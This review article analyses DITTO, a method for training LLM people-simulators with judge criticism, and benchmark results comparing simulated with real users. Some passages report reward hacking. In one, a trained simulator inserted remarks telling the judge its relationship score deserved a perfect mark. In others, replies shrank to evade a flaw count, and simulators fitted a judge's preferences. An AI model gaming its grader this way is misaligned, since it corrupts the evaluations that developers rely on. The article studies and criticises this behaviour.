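Suppose the model writes two drafts of a customer's complaint, which earn rewards of 0.2 and 0.4, and two refined rollouts, which earn 0.6 and 0.8. The mean of all four rewards is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224. For the refined rollouts alone, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage in the joint loss | Advantage in the feedback loss |
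|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.2 | −1.34 | – |
| Second draft | 0.4 | −0.45 | – |
| First refined rollout | 0.6 | 0.45 | −1 |
| Second refined rollout | 0.8 | 1.34 | 1 |

The joint loss makes the complaint that earned 0.6 more likely when the prompt contains no criticism, while the feedback loss makes it less likely when the prompt includes criticism. Without criticism, the model's attempts earned only 0.2 and 0.4, so writing the 0.6 complaint straight away would be an improvement. With criticism, the model also wrote a complaint that earned 0.8, so 0.6 is a relatively poor response to advice. Both losses update the same weights and may interfere with each other somewhat, but a language model can learn to respond differently to different prompts.

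Adding the refined rollouts also changes which drafts training encourages. Ordinary GRPO would compare only the two drafts, giving them advantages of −1 and 1, and would encourage the complaint that scored 0.4. In the joint group, which includes the refined rollouts, that complaint is below average, so DITTO discourages it.

DITTO can also learn when all the drafts are equally bad. If two drafts each earn a reward of 0.2, ordinary GRPO learns nothing from them. If both refined rollouts earn 0.6, the joint advantages are −1 for the drafts and 1 for the refined rollouts.

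The rewards offer some protection against bad advice, because training discourages refined rollouts that score below the group's mean. This protection fails if the judge's score reflects the same mistake as its advice.

### Criticism of a failed negotiation

Sun and colleagues print the judge's comments on one Sotopia scenario at two points in training. The simulator plays a seller who won't accept less than $17.30, and the buyer, Samuel, says he can't pay that much today. The negotiation fails both times. The table paraphrases the criticism. Each quality is scored on its own scale, and some scales include negative numbers.

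| Quality | Step 1 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | **1.** The seller never suggested an arrangement that could get Samuel to $17.30. | **3.** The seller came close with $15 plus a bonus, but found nothing simple enough for a buyer who wanted to pay cash with no conditions. |
| Relationship | **−1.** Samuel was respectful, and the seller was dismissive and cutting. | **1.** The seller should show more appreciation, simplify the deal and be willing to part on good terms. |
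| Knowledge | **2.** The seller learned Samuel's limit, but not whether he could pay the rest later. | **6.** The seller didn't find out whether Samuel objected to the price, the form of the deal or its complexity. |
| Believability | **7.** The seller was direct and consistent, but repetitive and sometimes theatrical. | **7.** The seller was plausible, but the bonus schemes were too elaborate and still theatrical. |
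| Money | **0.** Nothing was sold, so the result was neutral. | **−2.** The seller probably lost value by failing to make a sale. |

At step 1, the seller mostly rejects offers, saying things like "Don't waste my time again", and the judge recommends proposing a deal. By step 100, the seller proposes so many deals that the judge recommends making them simpler. Because the judge responds to each attempt, its advice can change as the simulator's faults change. A fixed instruction to propose more deals would have helped at first but done harm by step 100.

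The table also shows how unreliable the scores can be. The judge gave 0 for money at step 1 and −2 at step 100, although nothing was sold either time. In the worked example, such a difference between two rollouts would have changed their advantages even though their outcomes were the same.

It is also unclear whether the seller became more like a real person. The scores for goal, relationship and knowledge rose, while believability stayed at 7. This is only one scenario, but most of the advice in it is about negotiating well. Sotopia has no record of what a real seller did, and some real sellers would lose their temper and keep the goods. Training on this criticism is therefore better suited to producing a socially skilled character than an accurate copy of someone who negotiates badly.

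The criticism also includes details that the seller could learn only from the conversation, such as Samuel's offers of $14 and $16 and his refusal of any conditions. When the negotiation restarts, the seller can use these details as early as the first turn, and the joint loss may then train the simulator to guess at such details without any basis. Sun and colleagues don't describe a step that removes them from the criticism.

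A simulator can also learn to address the judge instead of the other person. In later training on Sotopia, Zhou and colleagues found that the model had started inserting remarks such as a claim that the relationship deserved a perfect score. They used another language model to detect these remarks and penalised them, which reduced their rate from 20–25% to almost zero. Evidently, developers who train a model with written criticism still need to check how it earns its reward.

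### Model, data and judges

Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model with eight billion parameters that can process images. They took 1,024 training instances from each of ten tasks, 10,240 in all. They trained the model with LoRA for about 100 steps, using groups of 8, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000005. Prompts and outputs could each be up to 8,192 tokens long.

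GPT-5-nano was the usual judge and also played the other speakers. For CoSER, the researchers used the stronger GPT-5.4 as the judge because its scores were more stable. In CoSER, the model being trained played every character in the scene, and each character received the reward for the whole conversation.

If the group size of 8 refers to *G*, as in the equations, each prompt produces eight drafts and eight refined rollouts. The judge then scores 16 rollouts and writes eight criticisms. The researchers compared DITTO with GRPO under the same settings, but they don't mention giving GRPO extra rollouts to match. Any advantage DITTO has over GRPO could therefore come partly from having twice as many attempts.

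It is not entirely clear how the researchers combined the ten tasks. The paper describes one collection of training instances and one resulting model, but the instructions for the code that Sun and colleagues released describe separate training for each task. FriendliAI's *Ditto 8B*, which reproduces the released model's documentation, describes the model as a single generalist distilled from a set of specialists. To distill specialists this way, researchers have each one answer training prompts, keep the high-reward answers, and train one model on them with SFT.

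The difference affects how often the model sees each instance. If a batch contains 64 prompts, 100 steps on the whole collection would use about 6,400 of the 10,240 instances. The same number of steps on a single task would go through its 1,024 instances about six times.

Zhou and colleagues trained specialists because, when they trained on all their tasks together, performance on some tasks improved slowly or stopped improving early. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't reliably preserve what each had learned. They used written criticism only for tasks with an LLM judge, and ordinary GRPO for tasks whose answers a program could check.

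### How DITTO differs from RLTF, ERL and SDPO

The methods most similar to DITTO also give a model criticism during training and teach it to work without that criticism afterwards, but they differ in where the criticism comes from and how the model learns from it.

| | RLTF's self-distillation | ERL | SDPO | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of criticism | A larger model | The model's own reflection | Error messages and successful attempts | An LLM judge |
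| Second attempt | Yes, unless the first is already good enough | Only if the first scored poorly | No | Yes, for every draft |
| Training without the criticism | Weights each revision by its reward minus the average first attempt's | Copies every revision with a reward above zero | Adjusts each token of the first attempt | Uses GRPO on drafts and refined rollouts together |
| Training with the criticism | Yes | Yes | No, the teacher only follows the model slowly | Yes, through the feedback loss |

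RLTF and ERL can treat the same revision differently from DITTO. Suppose the drafts earn 0.2 and 0.4 as before, but the refined rollouts earn 0.4 and 0.8. The refined rollout that earned 0.4 beats the drafts' mean of 0.3, so RLTF encourages it with a weight of 0.1. ERL's copying step gives it the same weight as the one that earned 0.8. DITTO compares it with the mean of all four rollouts, 0.45, and slightly discourages it, with an advantage of about −0.23.

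Sun and colleagues also say that DITTO's second attempt uses a reflection written by the judge, whereas RLTF uses the raw feedback, and that RLTF is designed for tasks with answers that can be checked. The second point is overstated, because Song and colleagues also trained their model to write stories, with an LLM judge providing the reward. DITTO's new step was to apply this kind of training to simulated people, in conversations as well as single answers.

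SDPO differs more fundamentally because it corrects the draft's tokens and has no refined rollout. If the seller insults Samuel in the first turn, SDPO can make the insult less likely, but the rest of the draft is still a conversation with a buyer who has been insulted. DITTO's refined rollout can show how the conversation might go without the insult. But SDPO can target the insulting words themselves, and Hübotter and colleagues point out that recalculating probabilities is much faster than generating new text. DITTO has to generate and judge a second conversation every time.

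## How well DITTO simulates people

Sun and colleagues tested DITTO on SOUL, a collection of tasks they assembled for training and testing simulators. SOUL now has more than 20 tasks, but the main results are for the original ten, which cover six aspects of human behaviour. The measure of success differs between these aspects, and only a few of the tasks compare the model with real people.

### The ten tasks

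Three tasks test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In a typical question, Ben puts his keys in a drawer and goes out, and Anne moves them to a box. The model is asked where Ben will look for them and should answer the drawer. ToMi asks such questions about short stories with varied wording. HiToM asks what one character thinks another character believes, and its characters sometimes lie. FanToM uses group conversations in which people come and go, so some miss what others hear.

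The two role-play tasks, LifeChoices and CoSER, use characters from novels. One LifeChoices question is about Amelia Choquet, a police cadet in *A Great Reckoning*. A professor offers to secure her place at the academy in return for sex, and threatens to expel her when she refuses. The model reads a long account of her life and picks one of four decisions. The correct answer is what she does in the book, which is to stand up to him. In CoSER, a scene scores well if the judge finds few flaws in it.

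Sotopia tests social skill in encounters such as a rent negotiation between a landlord and a tenant. The test uses 100 particularly hard scenarios, and the judge measures success by scoring seven qualities.

Mistakes tests whether a model can get mathematics wrong in the way a particular pupil would. For example, a pupil who adds fractions by adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers would choose 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, so the model has to choose 2/5 as well.

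In two tasks, the simulator plays a chatbot user. One of them, UserLLM, comes from the study that introduced UserLM. In one part of it, the user asks "who wrote come on up to the house", and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and offers to discuss the song's themes instead. The simulator passes if it asks again. Other parts test, for example, whether the simulator stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer to a quiz question, and whether it writes varied messages that an AI detector classifies as human-written.

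MirrorBench compares simulated conversations with real ones using six measures. Three measure the variety of the user's vocabulary. For the other three, an LLM judge rates how similar the simulated conversation is to the real one, tries to pick out the human in a blind comparison, and rates the simulated conversation by itself. In one real conversation, the user asked how lightning strikes happen, then asked for the explanation again as if for an eight-year-old. GPT-5.4, playing this user, opened by asking the assistant to make it even simpler, before it had explained anything. The judge caught this mistake in the blind comparison, but accepted the conversation as human when it saw only the simulated one.

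For persona simulation, SOUL uses the multiple-choice questions from *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The model reads a person's earlier messages and a new post, and must pick the person's reply from four options.

### The scores

Sun and colleagues compared DITTO with the model they started from, the same model after ordinary GRPO, and GPT-5.4. The table gives each score on a scale from 0 to 1.

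| Task | Standard of comparison | Starting model | GRPO | DITTO | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanToM | Correct answers | 0.780 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| HiToM | Correct answers | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| ToMi | Correct answers | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.930 | 0.880 |
| CoSER | Dialogue in a novel | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| LifeChoices | Decisions in a novel | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.870 |
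| Sotopia | A judge's criteria | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.300 |
| Mistakes | Errors that fit a misconception | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| MirrorBench | Mostly real conversations | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| UserLLM | Mostly rules and a judge | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
| TwinVoice | Replies by real people and characters | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| Average | | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 | 0.663 |

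DITTO's average score is 36% higher than the starting model's, but ordinary GRPO produced three quarters of that gain. Practising the tasks therefore mattered more than the written criticism, which added at most the remaining 0.048. It may have added less, because DITTO also had extra attempts.

DITTO's largest gains over GRPO were on TwinVoice (0.14), ToMi (0.11) and LifeChoices (0.11). GRPO did slightly better on CoSER and Mistakes. Sun and colleagues conclude that criticism helps most on subjective tasks and less on those that depend on reasoning, but this fits only some of the results. ToMi tests reasoning and has one right answer per question, yet its gain was among the largest. DITTO also did slightly worse than GRPO on CoSER, which is as subjective as any task in the collection.

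DITTO also beat GPT-5.4 on six of the ten tasks. This is a good result for a model with eight billion parameters, although DITTO was trained on all ten tasks and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model. More than half of DITTO's overall lead comes from UserLLM.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, and the documentation that FriendliAI reproduces for the released model, Ditto-8B, includes scores for several of them. On the original ten tasks, Ditto-8B averages 71.8 out of 100, compared with 73.1 for GPT-5.5, 72.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. A small open model that roughly matches much larger ones is still useful, especially for researchers who need millions of simulated messages.

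### How much chance could explain

Sun and colleagues tested each model on only 100 items per task, so some of the differences could be luck. For a task with right and wrong answers, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on *n* separate items, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For TwinVoice, the standard error of the difference is √(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.47 × 0.53/100), or about 0.07. The gain of 0.14 is therefore about two standard errors, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.28. It was also the largest of ten differences, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. The difference is 2.4 standard errors for ToMi and 1.8 for LifeChoices. On FanToM, HiToM and Mistakes, the differences are far too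 small to distinguish from chance.

The formula treats the two samples as independent, but both models may well have answered the same 100 questions. If so, the strength of the evidence depends on how often only one of them was right. If DITTO alone was right on 14 questions and GRPO alone on none, the gain would be about four standard errors. If those counts were 34 and 20, it would be only 1.9. Publishing both models' answers to each question would show what the counts were.

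Across the six tasks with right and wrong answers, DITTO's average gain over GRPO is 0.06, about two and a half standard errors, so DITTO probably really did better on these tasks overall, even though the gain on any one of them is uncertain. The standard error accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Scores could also differ if the same method were trained again, and Sun and colleagues report only one score per model and task.

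### Other algorithms on Sotopia

Sun and colleagues also trained models on Sotopia with their own versions of the earlier methods, to test whether it matters how criticism is used. DITTO led GRPO from the first training steps and finished ahead on most of the seven qualities. ERL, which copies successful second attempts, did worse. The researchers think its training became unstable because it doesn't compare each reward with the group's average. SDPO, which corrects the individual words of a first attempt, collapsed or nearly collapsed on every quality except secret-keeping. Combining SDPO with GRPO helped, but still did worse than DITTO.

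This is useful evidence for DITTO's design, but it comes from one task, and Sun and colleagues, who proposed the winning method, adapted the competing methods themselves. For example, SDPO needs a teacher that changes slowly, and they don't say whether theirs did.

The secret-keeping score measures whether a character avoids revealing private information, such as the fact that a tenant has nowhere else to go. This score got worse during training with GRPO, while DITTO preserved it better. Sun and colleagues say this is because a single reward gives a minor quality like secrecy very little influence, whereas the judge can write that the tenant gave too much away. They present DITTO's better secret-keeping as a safety benefit, since a model that practises negotiation could otherwise learn to disclose whatever helps close the deal.

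They also write that the reward did not directly optimise secrecy. DITTO may therefore have received information about secrets that GRPO did not, in which case GRPO's poor score is weak evidence about numerical rewards in general. A fairer comparison would give secrecy a larger weight in GRPO's reward. The secrecy score also means little by itself, because a character that has stopped conversing properly, as happened with SDPO, is unlikely to reveal anything.

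### What the tasks compare

A simulator that scores well on Sotopia does not necessarily simulate people well. Sotopia rewards skilled negotiation, as the example of Samuel and the seller showed, but a real tenant might blurt out that they are desperate.

This problem is clearest in the theory-of-mind tasks. People lose track of who knows what, particularly when they have to work out what Anne thinks Ben thinks Clara believes. A perfect score on HiToM therefore doesn't mean the model reasons as people do. Sun and colleagues list superhuman behaviour among the faults of existing simulators, yet three of their ten tasks give the highest scores to a model that is never wrong. Understanding other people's beliefs still helps a simulator, because a character who forgets what the others know will say strange things. But researchers who want a model to make human mistakes would have to compare its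 error rate with people's.

Mistakes is the only task that requires the model to produce errors, and DITTO did no better on it than GRPO, GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4. Even this task is narrower than imitating a pupil, because the prompt states the misconception and the model has to work out which answer follows from it. A real pupil might have several misconceptions, or might apply one inconsistently.

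In CoSER and LifeChoices, an author decided what the characters say and do. Novelists are often good observers of people, but they choose decisions that make a story work, and the model's training data may include discussion of the book. Still, people scored 92% on LifeChoices in the study that introduced it, so careful readers can usually infer the correct answers.

Only MirrorBench, most of TwinVoice and a small part of UserLLM compare the model's output with what real people wrote. DITTO beats GRPO by only 0.03 on MirrorBench. Some of the MirrorBench score comes from the blind comparison, which rewards win rates above one half even though these don't mean a closer resemblance to people.

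TwinVoice provides the most direct evidence about individuals. Of its 5,687 questions, 2,000 use posts from a Chinese microblog, 2,500 use Telegram messages, and 1,187 use characters from eight novels. On a subset of the questions, the majority vote of human judges was right 66% of the time. DITTO was right 61% of the time on its own sample, so it may not be far below human accuracy.

However, the wrong options could make the task easier than it looks. If a language model wrote them, a simulator can sometimes find the real reply by choosing the one that sounds least like a machine, without learning anything about the person. For the microblog questions, Du and colleagues used other people's replies to similar posts as the wrong options, and for the novels they used options written by a language model. They describe the wrong options for the Telegram questions as real messages in one place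 and as written by GPT-5 in another.

DITTO could have learned this trick, because GPT-5.4-mini drafted its training questions. A simple check would be to remove the person's earlier messages from the prompt. If accuracy then fell to 25%, the rate for guessing, that would show that DITTO had been using those messages to answer.

Recognising a reply is also easier than writing one. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 picked the right option 71.2% of the time. When it had to write a reply and a judge matched that reply to the options, the judge chose the real person's reply only 48.5% of the time. SOUL includes only the multiple-choice version, so DITTO's largest gain over GRPO doesn't show that DITTO writes more like the person.

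### Fitting a judge's standards

Much of the evidence on the tasks where DITTO writes its own messages comes from LLM judges. The judges that criticised DITTO in training also scored its conversations in Sotopia, CoSER and part of UserLLM. A high score could therefore mean that DITTO has become more like people, or that it has learned to write what these judges score highly.

A simulator *fits a judge's standards* when it learns to behave how the judge thinks people behave, or should behave, rather than how they actually do. This resembles overfitting to stated preferences, except that the model follows what the judge says about people in general rather than what one person says about themselves.

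In the song example, suppose 60 out of 100 real users would ask again who wrote the song, and the other 40 would accept the offer to talk about its themes. A simulator that copies these proportions scores 0.6, while one that always asks again scores 1. If the judge criticises users who give way, DITTO's training will push the simulated users to ask again every time, which raises the score but makes them less realistic.

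This could happen faster with written criticism than with a score, because a model can learn a judge's mistakes from criticism as efficiently as it learns good behaviour.

The method of scoring can create a further problem. In CoSER, the score for each aspect of a scene is

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(100,\ 100 - 5\,(F - 0.3N))\big)$$

where *F* is the total severity of the flaws and *N* is the number of turns by the characters. The 34.5 for GPT-4o's overly kind Mr Bennet corresponds to 13 turns and a total severity of 17. If he had said less, the judge might have found only seven points' worth of flaws, and the score would have been 84.5. The formula makes some allowance for the number of turns, but none for how much a character says in each one.

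Zhou and colleagues found that models do exploit this kind of scoring. Training on CoSER badly distorted the length of replies. On Humanual, the collection of real comments, reviews and messages used to test HumanLM, replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm fine", which contain hardly anything to criticise. The researchers replaced the error count with a list of criteria. For Humanual, they also rewarded replies for matching the length and some of the words of the real ones, and the replies stopped shrinking.

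Sun and colleagues answer a related objection, that DITTO might simply have absorbed the abilities of a stronger judge. They say it scores higher than GPT-5-nano, its usual judge, on all the tasks. It does on nine of them, but on Mistakes GPT-5-nano scored 0.580 and DITTO 0.560. The comparison is good evidence that DITTO didn't merely copy the judge's abilities, but DITTO could still have learned to produce what that judge prefers.

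Human ratings would help, and Sun and colleagues list the checks that earlier studies made of their judges. The evidence is uneven:

| Task | Comparison of judge and people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia | GPT-4 with human scores | Closest for goals, money and relationships |
| CoSER | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with three annotators on 60 samples | 68.6% and 77.5% agreement |
| MirrorBench | Judge with annotators on 100 conversations per measure | Strong for similarity, moderate for the blind comparison |
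| UserLLM | None reported | – |

The checks for Sotopia and CoSER used different judges from those that trained and scored DITTO. In CoSER, a score based on counting short word sequences shared with the original dialogue matched people's judgments 75.3% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary conversations may also become less reliable once a model has been trained for a hundred steps to score well with it. Sun and colleagues report no human ratings of DITTO's own conversations, whereas Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to check Turing-RL.

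Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may share biases, and suggest using human feedback to correct these. They also mention the cost of running the judges and say that the tests are only in English, although the original TwinVoice was multilingual. Some of the limits they state concern a jury of several judges, whose averaged scores should be less noisy if the judges make independent errors. The experiments they describe use one judge per task, so their scores don't benefit from this averaging.

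### Later tests

The released model has since been tested on tasks outside the original ten. Sun and colleagues expanded SOUL to include Humanual, and the documentation that FriendliAI reproduces gives scores for all six Humanual collections. Ditto-8B scored lower than the model it started from on every one, and the average fell from 37.5 to 33.8 out of 100. The drop was largest for opinions on personal dilemmas, from 37.2 to 30.3, and negligible for book reviews.

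The other additions show little benefit either. Of the 13 tasks in this table that were not among the original ten, Ditto-8B scored below its starting model on ten and gained between 0.7 and 3 points on the other three. The documentation doesn't list the tasks that the specialists combined in Ditto-8B were trained on. If they were trained on the original ten, the skills they learned did not carry over to predicting what a given person would write. Training directly on the new tasks did help in Zhou and colleagues' project, whose final model scored above the same starting model on all six Humanual collections.

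In *MIMESIS*, researchers at Meta also tested Ditto-8B. The table compares their results with those in the model's documentation. SimArena-Doc measures how closely simulated users match real users who are getting help with a document.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, documentation | Ditto-8B, documentation | Qwen3-8B, *MIMESIS* | Ditto-8B, *MIMESIS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLLM | 46.0 | 91.5 | 43.6 | 94.1 |
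| MirrorBench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 43.6 | 64.8 |
| SimArena-Doc | 83.6 | 84.4 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Humanual, chat messages | 24.7 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| Sotopia | 27.7 | 45.8 | 58.7 | 46.4 |

The Meta results confirm the large gains on UserLLM and MirrorBench and the loss on Humanual's chat messages. On Sotopia they reverse the original finding, with Ditto-8B scoring 12 points below Qwen3-8B.

The two groups evidently scored Sotopia differently, since GPT-5.5 got 31.9 in the documentation and 70.9 in *MIMESIS*. Ditto-8B's score barely changed, while the scores of models without its training roughly doubled. A change of scale alone would have raised Ditto-8B's score too and left it ahead of Qwen3-8B. Zhou and colleagues' model, which had also practised Sotopia with written criticism, fell from 49.2 to 39.1. Both trained models may have learned to meet the original judge's standards, although a different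 conversation partner or different instructions could have had the same effect. Scoring one set of conversations with both judges would show which explanation is right.

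## Simulated users compared with real ones in tests of AI assistants

Changing the set-up of the Sotopia test reversed DITTO's result. Developers run a similar risk when they test an assistant on simulated customers, because the score depends partly on how those customers behave. In a typical test, a simulated customer asks to return a parcel or change a flight, and the assistant looks up the order and acts on it. The developer then uses the share of tasks completed to predict how well the assistant will do with people. Developers can also use simulated users to train an assistant, for example by using the ratings in the users' latent evaluation states as rewards, as Naous and colleagues did. The difference between results with simulated and real people is called the *sim-to-real gap*, a term from robotics.

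### The same tasks with 451 people

Two months before DITTO appeared, its lead researchers measured the gap between simulated and real users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service assistants, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task has written instructions for the customer, a database, and company rules for the assistant. At the end, a program checks whether the database has changed as it should.

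The researchers had 451 Americans play the customers, following the task instructions that simulators normally receive. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2, so that only the customer differed. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the customers were people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

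The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Containing "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Proposing another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the participant typed only the name and ZIP code. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant in eight, although the participant had to repeat the details after an authentication error.

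Real customers may be even harder for an assistant to handle than the study's participants. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and kept only those in which participants had followed their role with reasonable effort. A customer who misreads a question or gives up halfway would have failed this screening. Participants also had no money at stake, which probably made them more patient.

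### Behaving like people and predicting success

Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator's behaviour matched people's with the Dice coefficient. For a measure with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, it is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 200 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48 out of 100. The coefficient compares averages, so a simulator that is always moderately polite could score 100 even if real people are either very polite or not polite at all.

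A separate measure, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), concerns the assistant's success. The researchers sort the tasks into levels of difficulty and compare success rates within each level:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b\,\big|s_b^{\text{sim}} - s_b^{\text{human}}\big|$$

Here $s_b$ is the success rate at level *b*, and $w_b$ is that level's share of the tasks. An ECE of 0.10 means the simulated success rate is off by ten percentage points on average.

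The *User-Sim Index* averages six scores, of which four measure behaviour, one measures success rates and one measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The four models trained to imitate people also scored below DeepSeek-V3.1, with 62.0 for UserLM and 46.9 for a version of HumanLM trained on opinions. The assistant was less successful with each of these four models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

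Models often do well on one component of the index and poorly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 0.081, the same as the average between groups of participants, but its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 had the most human-like reactions to problems of any model, but its ECE was 0.172. A simulator can therefore forecast success fairly well while writing unlike a customer, so the ECE is more useful than the index to a developer who needs only the forecast.

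The simulators also rated the assistant generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed averaged 1.11 points above people's on a three-point scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

The program's verdicts didn't match people's opinions either. Participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Some of these verdicts may be wrong, because τ-bench has known faults and accepts only one final state of the database. Participants may also have been wrong in some cases, because they couldn't see the database and could have believed an assistant that wrongly told them a refund was on its way.

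### Which users the simulation represents badly

The participants in that study were all in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared different groups of users. Its participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each in three age bands, and young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight of the nine groups had about 40 people each, and the group of older AAVE speakers had 22, for a total of roughly 340.

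Each participant did four of 18 retail tasks, two harder and two easier. GPT-4o was always the assistant and also played the simulated customer. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions, so neither people nor the simulator had a character to act out. They chose the tasks by how often the assistant succeeded in five runs with the simulated customer, taking three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50%.

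| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulation represented AAVE speakers worst. The assistant also served them worse, and that difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the two American groups were almost 19 points apart. Because every AAVE speaker was Black and every Standard English speaker was White, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between these groups. Differences in success between countries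 were not significant.

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulated average was almost exactly right, but only because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. Across all the American participants, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks that it had never completed with the simulated customer, and in 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. Part of the gap between 0% and 30.8% comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that the assistant completes one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the assistant would have completed some of the "impossible" tasks on another try with the same simulator.

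The calibration errors for single groups are also imprecise. A group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of around seven points by chance. The comparison between all AAVE speakers and all Standard English speakers is more reliable because it uses several times as many conversations.

Tests with simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was responsible for each failure. With simulated customers, they blamed the assistant alone in 48.9% of cases and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real customers, they blamed the assistant in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes, even though helping confused customers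 might matter more.

An assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Simulated customers can make an assistant look better or worse than it is, so developers can't correct every result by subtracting the same number of points.

### Ranking assistants

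A developer choosing between assistants may need only their ranking, which a simulator would still get right if it added ten points to every assistant's score. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulators rank assistants correctly, using the same 909 conversations that Naous and colleagues used to check their simulators' ratings. In these conversations, 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

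GPT-4o played each user in a new conversation with the same assistant and also rated the result. The researchers averaged the ratings for each assistant by difficulty level or document type, which gave 27 averages per task. They then computed the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings.

| Ratings based on | Mathematics | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversation, no user profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
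| Simulated conversation, best user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Real conversation, rated by GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.89 |

A profile described traits such as the length of the user's messages, whether they asked for clarification and what they already knew. For mathematics, describing how the user interacted was enough, while for documents the full profile worked best. A profile cut the simulated pupil's messages from about 90 words to 24, much closer to the real average of 16. A simulated tutoring session cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

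These correlations are encouraging, but a developer testing a new assistant would probably get lower ones. The researchers extracted each profile from the conversation they were simulating, and new users have no such conversation. For documents, people rated all but two weak assistants similarly, so part of the correlation may come from recognising those two. Averaging also hides how much users disagree. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

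Dou and colleagues then used the simulators to rank 18 assistants. GPT-5 scored highest for tutoring, at 8.89, and GPT-4.1 scored 8.87. The correlation of 0.77 gives little support for ranking assistants with scores this close, because it also includes much weaker assistants.

### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

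Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulated customer to use polite phrases sparingly. This change alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans increased it by 8.6. With so few tasks, shifts of this size could easily be due to chance, and they give no reason to think that a name makes a simulator more representative.

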